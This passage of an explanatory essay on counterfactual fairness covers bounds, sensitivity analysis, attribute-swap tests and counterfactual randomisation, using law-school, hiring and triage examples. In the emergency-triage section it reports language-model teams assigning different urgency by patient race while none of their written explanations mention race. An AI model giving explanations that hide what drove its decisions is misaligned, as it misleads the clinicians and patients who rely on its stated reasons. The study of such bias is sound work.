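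A worst-case bound avoids this problem by giving the lowest and highest values among all models that fit the data and assumptions. Every analyst would calculate the same bound for the school, 20% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues show how to write such a bound for any counterfactual probability as an optimization problem. Solving it exactly can take far too long for large graphs, so they approximate the bound by sampling, as Rho and colleagues later did.

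Zhang and colleagues report that large samples remove the bias from a skewed prior, which is true of the 100% interval but not the 95% interval. As the sample grows, the ends of the 100% interval approach the worst-case bound, provided the prior doesn't exclude any possible value, so all three of our analysts would agree on that interval. Even in a large sample, the 95% interval leaves out the values that the prior makes unlikely.

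Infinitely many models could have generated the data, and there is no neutral way to count them, which undermines Rho and colleagues' description of their 95% interval as covering 95% of those models. *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2021) also found in simulations that a prior that looks harmless can strongly favour some answers. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled values, but 4,000 samples may not include a model near either extreme.

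Worst-case bounds are better than Bayesian intervals for deciding whether the data prove or rule out unfairness, but they are often too wide to do either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the bounds on the share of units that would respond only under treatment were 0% and 68%, while the true share was 19%. A Bayesian interval can be narrower, but readers need to know the prior and how much the interval changes with a different one.

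### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

Another approach is sensitivity analysis, in which we vary an unknown quantity and see when the conclusion changes. It doesn't require a probability for each value.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this to the law school survey. They began with a causal model in which race affects students' earlier grades and their LSAT scores, and the grades also affect the LSAT scores. The model assumes that its error terms, which represent the remaining influences on grades and LSAT scores, are unrelated. A hidden cause of both, such as motivation, could violate that assumption.

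They built a predictor that is fair under this model, then varied the correlation between the two error terms. For each correlation, they refitted the model, calculated what each student's grades and LSAT score would have been with a different race, and ran the predictor on the results. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction, which would be zero if the original model were true.

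Unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation increased from 0 to about 0.1, stayed roughly level until about 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the second. Very little confounding can therefore overturn a finding of exact fairness, but the amount of unfairness changes slowly as confounding increases further.

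The predictor always had a lower unfairness figure than two ordinary predictors, one using every variable and one leaving out race. The figures aren't quite comparable, though, because for the ordinary predictors the researchers measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a student's race.

They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation. With three error terms, they had to search by computer for the combination of correlations that produced the most unfairness, because setting every correlation as high as possible can give an impossible combination. For example, one error term can't have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other.

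The analysis varies only the correlation between the error terms of different features, not the correlation between the error terms and race, which selection into law school could create. It also keeps each student's error terms the same when their race changes. If every effect were a constant number of points, varying the correlation between error terms would make no difference, because the average gap between racial groups would determine the total effect of race on LSAT scores, however much of it passed through earlier grades.

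For our law school, a more revealing choice would be ρ, the correlation between a person's background values in the two groups. Li and colleagues suggest varying such a correlation from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, background values have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For the applicant from group 0 who scored 60, the formula (X − 10A)/20 gives an actual prediction of 3.0. If the applicant had been in group 1, the average prediction would be 2.5 + 0.5ρ.

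If the school tolerates a difference of 0.1 in the average, the formula passes for this applicant as long as ρ is at least 0.8. The school can ask people who know how schooling and tests work whether a correlation that high is plausible. Even at 0.8, the hypothetical prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the applicant's own prediction could easily differ by more than 0.1.

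## Tests that change what the decision maker sees

An attribute-swap test avoids guessing an applicant's missing score by keeping the recorded score. The school changes only the group on the applicant's form and runs the model again. The test is easy to run, requires no causal model and can give an exact result for a single file, but it doesn't measure counterfactual fairness.

### Running a model twice on one file

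Ŷ(a, x) is the prediction a model makes from group a and features x. For our applicant from group 0, who scored 60, the test compares Ŷ(0, 60) with Ŷ(1, 60). The unit is now the model together with the file, rather than the applicant, and the school can observe both of this unit's potential outcomes. A frozen model, which no longer learns or changes, meets Holland's conditions of temporal stability and causal transience, because a run tomorrow gives the same result as a run today and the first run does not affect the second.

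Both conditions can fail if the tester is careless. If the supplier updates the model between the two runs, the update could explain a difference in the predictions. If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, its second answer may depend on its first. The tester should therefore use one fixed version of the model and clear any memory before each run.

Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can give different answers. Suppose such a model recommends an applicant 60% of the time, whatever group is on the form. A tester who runs each version of the file once will get different answers 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), although the group has no effect. The tester should run each version many times and compare how often the model recommends the applicant. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about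 7 percentage points, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Running each version 2,000 times reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points.

Repeating the swap test does not change the score of 60 that the applicant earned as a member of group 0, which appears in both versions of the file. The test therefore compares Ŷ(0, X₀) with Ŷ(1, X₀), but counterfactual fairness requires comparing Ŷ(0, X₀) with Ŷ(1, X₁).

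### Passing an unfair model and failing a fair one

Suppose belonging to group 1 adds one point to everyone's score, so X = A + U. The table shows how four predictors would treat someone from group 0.

| Predictor | Change when only the form changes | Change if the person had belonged to group 1 | Swap test | Counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +1 | Passes | No |
| X − A | −1 | 0 | Fails | Yes |
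| X + A | +1 | +2 | Fails | No |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | Passes | Yes |

The first two rows match the pattern of the school's formulas X/20 and (X − 10A)/20. The predictor X does not use the form, so it would pass every swap test even if group membership raised X by fifty points. The predictor X − A fails because changing the form to group 1 subtracts a point from the prediction without adding the point that membership would have added to X. Passing a swap test is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for counterfactual fairness.

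In Kusner and colleagues' red car example, the insurer's unfair predictor would likewise pass the swap test, and its fair one would fail.

For a linear predictor Ŷ = bX + cA, with X = tA + U, a swap from group 0 to group 1 changes the prediction by c. A real change of group would change it by bt + c. The school can measure b and c exactly by running the model on edited files, but it can't measure t this way, because t is the effect of the group on the applicant's score, which doesn't depend on the model. The predictor passes the swap test if c = 0 and is counterfactually fair if c = −bt. Both conditions can hold only if the group doesn't affect the score or the model doesn't use the score.

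If the group affects nothing else in the file, the swap test and counterfactual fairness make the same comparison. Otherwise, a failed test can still show unfairness with the help of an assumption about direction. Suppose a model gives higher predictions to group 1 at every score, and never lowers a prediction because of a higher score. If our applicant would have scored at least 60 in group 1, then

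Ŷ(1, X₁) ≥ Ŷ(1, X₀) > Ŷ(0, X₀),

so the prediction would have been higher in group 1. The school would need to defend the claim that belonging to group 1 wouldn't have lowered the applicant's score, but it wouldn't need to know how many points the group was worth. The same reasoning doesn't condemn X − A, because that predictor gives lower predictions to group 1 at every score.

### A race label in emergency notes

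Swap tests are popular for language models, which read free text that a tester can easily edit. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested teams of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The teams read 120 real hospital cases, each written up in several versions that differed only in the patient's race. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then exchanged views in two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision.

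The researchers tested five models and four communication patterns, which determined what copies could read each other's answers. They ran every combination three times at a setting that makes the output partly random. The main outcome was the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

The copies' separate answers already depended on the label. For each model, the table compares the Black and White versions of a case 1,440 times, or 12 times per case:

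| Model | Comparisons with different urgency | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Some of these differences could be random, but random differences should go in each direction about equally often. The Black version was the more urgent one in 462 of the 574.

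Discussion didn't remove the gap. In all 20 combinations, the teams' final decisions were on average more urgent for the Black version, by 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in twenty up by one level. Of the 60 separate runs, 57 had an average gap in this direction and three had an average gap of exactly zero.

Wang and colleagues then removed every word about race from the material that the final step received. The gap changed by at most about 0.02 in any combination, and in several it grew slightly. The label had already influenced the urgency levels and test orders that the copies chose, and the final step used those numbers. Like predictor X in the earlier table, the final step ignored race but used inputs that depended on it. A tester who changed only the label at the final step and kept the copies' numbers fixed would have found nothing wrong.

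The researchers found the gap because they could rerun the whole team from the beginning under both labels and compare the numbers the copies produced. To do the same, the law school would have to rerun the applicant's childhood and entrance test.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In a further test, the copies of two models gave reasons for their decisions. The level of urgency differed in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Asking each copy to recognise and correct its own bias made the final gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

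The study is strong evidence that the label itself affected these teams. It can't show how a patient's care would have differed if the patient had been of another race, because the rest of the note would probably have differed too. The patient might have come to hospital earlier, had different illnesses, or met a nurse who described the same pain differently.

The gap also doesn't prove that the teams violated the 2017 definition. If hospital notes understated Black patients' symptoms, a model that raised their urgency by exactly the right amount would be counterfactually fair but still fail the swap test, as X − A does. Wang and colleagues reject the suggestion that the extra urgency is harmless or corrective, arguing that it follows a label rather than the patient's needs and uses up limited emergency care. Their results give no reason to think that the models were making an accurate correction.

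One remedy was to remove every mention of race from the note given to each copy. This made the gap zero by construction and hardly changed accuracy. A team that never receives the label will pass every test that swaps the label, even if other details in the note depend on the patient's race.

### Neutralising protected attributes in a hiring audit

An audit can change more than one field. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, separates a model's "merit" features, such as education, from protected attributes and their close proxies. The audit gives everybody the same values for the protected attributes and proxies, leaves the merit features alone, and scores each person again. It flags any decision that changes.

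Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so he trained classifiers on the census and Florida court records that many fairness studies use. In the census data, a prediction of high income stood in for advancing a candidate. These were the results on people the classifiers had not trained on:

| | Census records | Court records |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Decisions that changed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
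| Rejections that became acceptances | 0.90% | 2.65% |

In the census data, by contrast, most of the changes were from acceptance to rejection. About 7.1% of people lost an acceptance when the audit neutralised their protected inputs, more than half of the 12.8% whom the classifier had accepted. This is surprising because Barach describes the neutral values as those of the privileged group. Giving a man the value "male" doesn't change his input, yet men's scores fell by 7.5 points on average. Either the adjustment for age lowered them, or the neutral values were closer to those of an average candidate. With different neutral values, the audit would flag different people.

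The audit ranked the changed decisions above the others almost perfectly (0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Barach defines a biased decision as one that this same swap changes, so the result shows only that large shifts in score tend to change decisions. It does not show that the audit finds discrimination by an independent standard.

Reversing every flagged decision didn't make the groups' acceptance rates equal. In the census data, women's acceptance rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features, such as education and working hours, that correlate with the protected attributes. Whether that gap is counterfactually unfair depends on how sex affects education and working hours, and the audit holds both fixed. Barach acknowledges this limit and describes the method as based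 on the model, not on a causal account of the world. As a test of the model, it can help a reviewer find decisions that depended directly on a protected input.

### Names on résumés

Researchers can't show an employer the same résumé under two names and hold everything else constant. The employer will probably recognise it the second time, and even one who doesn't may have filled the job in between. Experimenters therefore use Holland's statistical solution and send résumés with randomly chosen names to many employers.

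The fairness example in *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) comes from the best-known experiment of this kind, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Names such as Lakisha and Jamal led employers to think that an applicant was Black, so the experiment changed perceived race. Because the applicants were fictional, the researchers could keep qualifications unrelated to the name, so the experiment leaves out any effect of lived race on qualifications.

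Suppose researchers send one application to each of a very large number of employers, choosing at random whether it carries a name typical of group 0 or group 1. Employers invite 10% of the applicants with group 0 names to an interview and 6% of those with group 1 names. Because the names were random, the four-percentage-point gap is the average effect of the name on these employers, and at least some of them must have responded to it.

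It doesn't show how many did. By the bounds for acceptance rates in the previous section, the share of employers whose decision depends on the name is between 4% and 16%:

| | Invite whatever the name | Invite only with a group 0 name | Invite only with a group 1 name | Never invite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest employers respond to the name | 6% | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| Most employers respond to the name | 0% | 10% | 6% | 84% |

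At least 40%, and possibly all, of the employers who invited an applicant with a group 0 name would have ignored the same résumé with a group 1 name. The researchers can't tell which employers those are.

Sending several résumés to each employer helps, but the résumés have to differ or the employer will notice. Suppose each employer gets four, two with names from each group. An employer who decides each application by coin toss has a 1 in 16 chance of inviting both applicants from group 0 and neither from group 1. Among 1,000 such employers, about 62 would look like clear cases of discrimination. With many more applications, researchers could estimate an employer's habits fairly well if those habits stayed the same and the résumés were comparable, but they would still see only one response to each application.

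The test also depends on the name being the only sign of race. Raghavan and Bareinboim make this assumption in their example and find it easier to defend when the application process is highly standardised. A name can also suggest social class or age, and the gap then includes employers' responses to those traits.

### Sending different names to different decision makers

Raghavan and Bareinboim ask what an experimenter can learn about counterfactuals if each unit can go through a given mechanism only once. A mechanism is one step in the causal process, such as one committee's decision about one candidate. But a candidate's file may go through several mechanisms, and the experimenter can sometimes give each of them a different value of the same attribute. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation. They call a counterfactual distribution "realizable" if an experimenter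 can use such actions to draw samples from it.

One of their examples is software that issues speeding tickets from video. An auditor suspects that it penalises red cars for their colour. Lending drivers cars of random colours would not isolate the software's response to colour, because other road users may react to a red car and so change its speed. The auditor can instead recolour the cars in the footage. A blue car recoloured red keeps its original speed, so any change in the chance of a ticket comes from the software's direct response to colour. This is an attribute-swap test with speed in place of the test score.

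Their fairness example goes further. A college has one model that screens CVs for admission and another that screens them for a scholarship. The college wants every candidate from group 1 who clears the admissions screening but is refused a scholarship to be someone who would also have been refused it as a member of group 0. Let Dₐ be the admissions decision when that model receives a name typical of group a, and Fₐ the scholarship decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Raghavan and Bareinboim measure unfairness as

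|P(D₁ = 1, F₁ = 0) − P(D₁ = 1, F₀ = 0)|.

In an ordinary experiment, the college puts one name on the CV and sends it to both models. That gives D₁ with F₁, or D₀ with F₀, but never D₁ with F₀. The college can get that combination by sending the CV to the admissions model with a group 1 name and to the scholarship model with a group 0 name.

To see why it matters, imagine 100 CVs with these outcomes:

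| Number of CVs | Admission, group 1 name | Admission, group 0 name | Scholarship, group 1 name | Scholarship, group 0 name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Fifty candidates clear admissions and are refused a scholarship whether the college puts group 1 names or group 0 names on all the CVs, so an ordinary experiment reveals no problem. If the college sends group 1 names to the admissions model and group 0 names to the scholarship model, the number falls to 40. The measure is 50% − 40% = 10%. The difference comes from the ten candidates in the third row, who would lose a scholarship because of a group 1 name.

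Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 cases in which the college trained its models to reduce unfairness as measured by ordinary experiments. In nearly half of them, the true measure of unfairness was still above 5%. When the training used the mixed combination directly, the models almost always met the requirement.

The measure is weaker than the college's stated aim because it compares two totals. Suppose ten of the 40 candidates in the second row would get a scholarship only with a group 1 name. Sending the two models different names would then give 50 candidates instead of 40, and the measure would be zero. Yet the scholarship decision would depend on the name for 20 candidates who clear admissions with a group 1 name. To rule this out, the college would need F₁ and F₀ for the same candidate.

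A frozen scholarship model could be run twice. Raghavan and Bareinboim leave simulators and open-source language models out of their analysis. Their method is more useful when the two decisions come from human committees, because each committee can consider a candidate afresh only once.

### Why nobody can sample both scores

Different names work here because admissions and scholarships are separate mechanisms. Suppose instead that an interviewer meets every candidate first, and both committees rely on the interviewer's score. D₁ would then require the score the interviewer gives after seeing a group 1 name, and F₀ would require the score after seeing a group 0 name. The interviewer can meet a candidate for the first time only once, so no experiment can produce both D₁ and F₀ for the same candidate.

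Raghavan and Bareinboim turn this reasoning into a general test. The test starts with a list of the variables in the counterfactual and every variable that helps produce them. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can sample the counterfactual's distribution. Otherwise, an experimenter with enough control over each mechanism's inputs can sample it.

A person's X₀ and X₁ cannot be observed together, because they are the same variable under two settings. Observing both would require one mechanism, here everything from childhood to the entrance test, to run twice for the same person. Holland's Fundamental Problem therefore follows from the rule that each mechanism runs only once for each person. Raghavan and Bareinboim add that Holland's statement alone doesn't determine which combinations of different variables, such as D₁ with F₀, can be observed together.

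The same test applies to the definition of counterfactual fairness, which for our applicant requires the distribution of Ŷ₁ given A = 0 and X = 60. If the predictor uses the score, Ŷ₁ depends on X₁, while the 60 on file is X₀. No experiment can sample this distribution because the score appears in it under both settings of A. The attribute-swap test is possible because it needs only Ŷ(1, X₀), where the score appears under only one setting.

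Raghavan and Bareinboim offer their result as an answer to critics who call counterfactuals untestable. They are right that some counterfactuals can be tested, including the two committees' decisions. But Dawid's objection still holds for the 2017 definition whenever the predictor depends on features that group membership affects.

Removing the score from the condition would leave the more modest question of what predictions members of group 0 would have received, on average, in group 1. This question formally passes the test because only X₁ appears in it. To run the experiment, someone would have to record each child's actual group and then make everything that follows respond as if the child belonged to the other group. Park and Lee (2026) warn in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that "a mathematically defined counterfactual need not be experimentally available".

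### What counterfactual experiments can still add

A distribution that nobody can sample might still be identifiable, meaning that researchers can calculate it from distributions they can sample. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an algorithm for determining when this is possible. The algorithm takes a causal graph and any collection of data, including data from counterfactual randomisation, and either returns a formula for the counterfactual or correctly reports that none exists.

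They also prove that if no experiment could sample a counterfactual distribution even in principle, then a causal graph and all the data that experiments could produce are not enough to identify it. Identifying it requires further assumptions, such as a particular form for the equations. For the law school, even perfect knowledge of the graph and unlimited experiments would not determine Ŷ₁ for an applicant who scored 60 in group 0.

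*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) also treats the relationship between one person's outcomes as the analyst's assumption, separate from the constraints that experiments can usually test. Its method requires the analyst to choose this relationship rather than estimate it.

Counterfactual randomisation can still narrow the bounds. Suppose a college offers students online tutoring, in-person tutoring or no tutoring. Half choose none, 30% choose online and 20% choose in-person. Of those who choose none, 60% fail. The college wants to know how many of the students who failed without tutoring would have passed with in-person tutoring.

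In an ordinary trial, the college assigns students to tutoring at random, and 57% of those who get it in person pass. In its normal records, half of the students who choose in-person tutoring pass, which accounts for 10 of the 57 points. The other 47 points come from students who would have chosen online tutoring or none, in unknown proportions. If everyone who would have chosen online tutoring passes, they contribute 30 points, which leaves 17 for those who would have chosen none. The pass rate with tutoring in this last group would then be 34%, below the 40% who pass without it, so tutoring might help none of those who failed. If nobody in the online group passes, the rate would be 94%, and tutoring might help all of those who failed. The bounds on the share it would help are therefore 0% and 100%.

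Suppose the college asks students what they would choose, then assigns them at random. This is another form of counterfactual randomisation, because the college records each student's natural choice before overriding it. Among students who would have chosen no tutoring, 70% pass with tutoring in person. Only 40% would have passed without it, so at least 30 of those 70 percentage points must come from the 60% who would have failed. Tutoring in person would therefore have helped at least half of the failing students pass, and the bounds narrow to 50% and 100%. With only two options, the college could have worked out the 70% from the ordinary trial and its records, so asking first helps only when there are three or more options.

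Raghavan and Bareinboim found the same pattern in simulations of the speeding software with cars of three colours. Recoloured footage narrowed the range of possible values for the chance that a driver whose car colour and outcome were known would have got a ticket in a car of another colour. For the software's direct response to colour, the footage reduced the range to the single true value.

The school wants to know how many applicants who failed the test in group 0 would have passed in group 1, a question of the same form as the college's. To use these bounds, the school needs to know how often members of group 0 would have passed if they had belonged to group 1. It can't ask applicants which group they would have chosen and then assign them to another, so it has to assume that A is ignorable and use group 1's actual pass rate. That gives the same lower bound the school could already calculate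 from its ordinary records.
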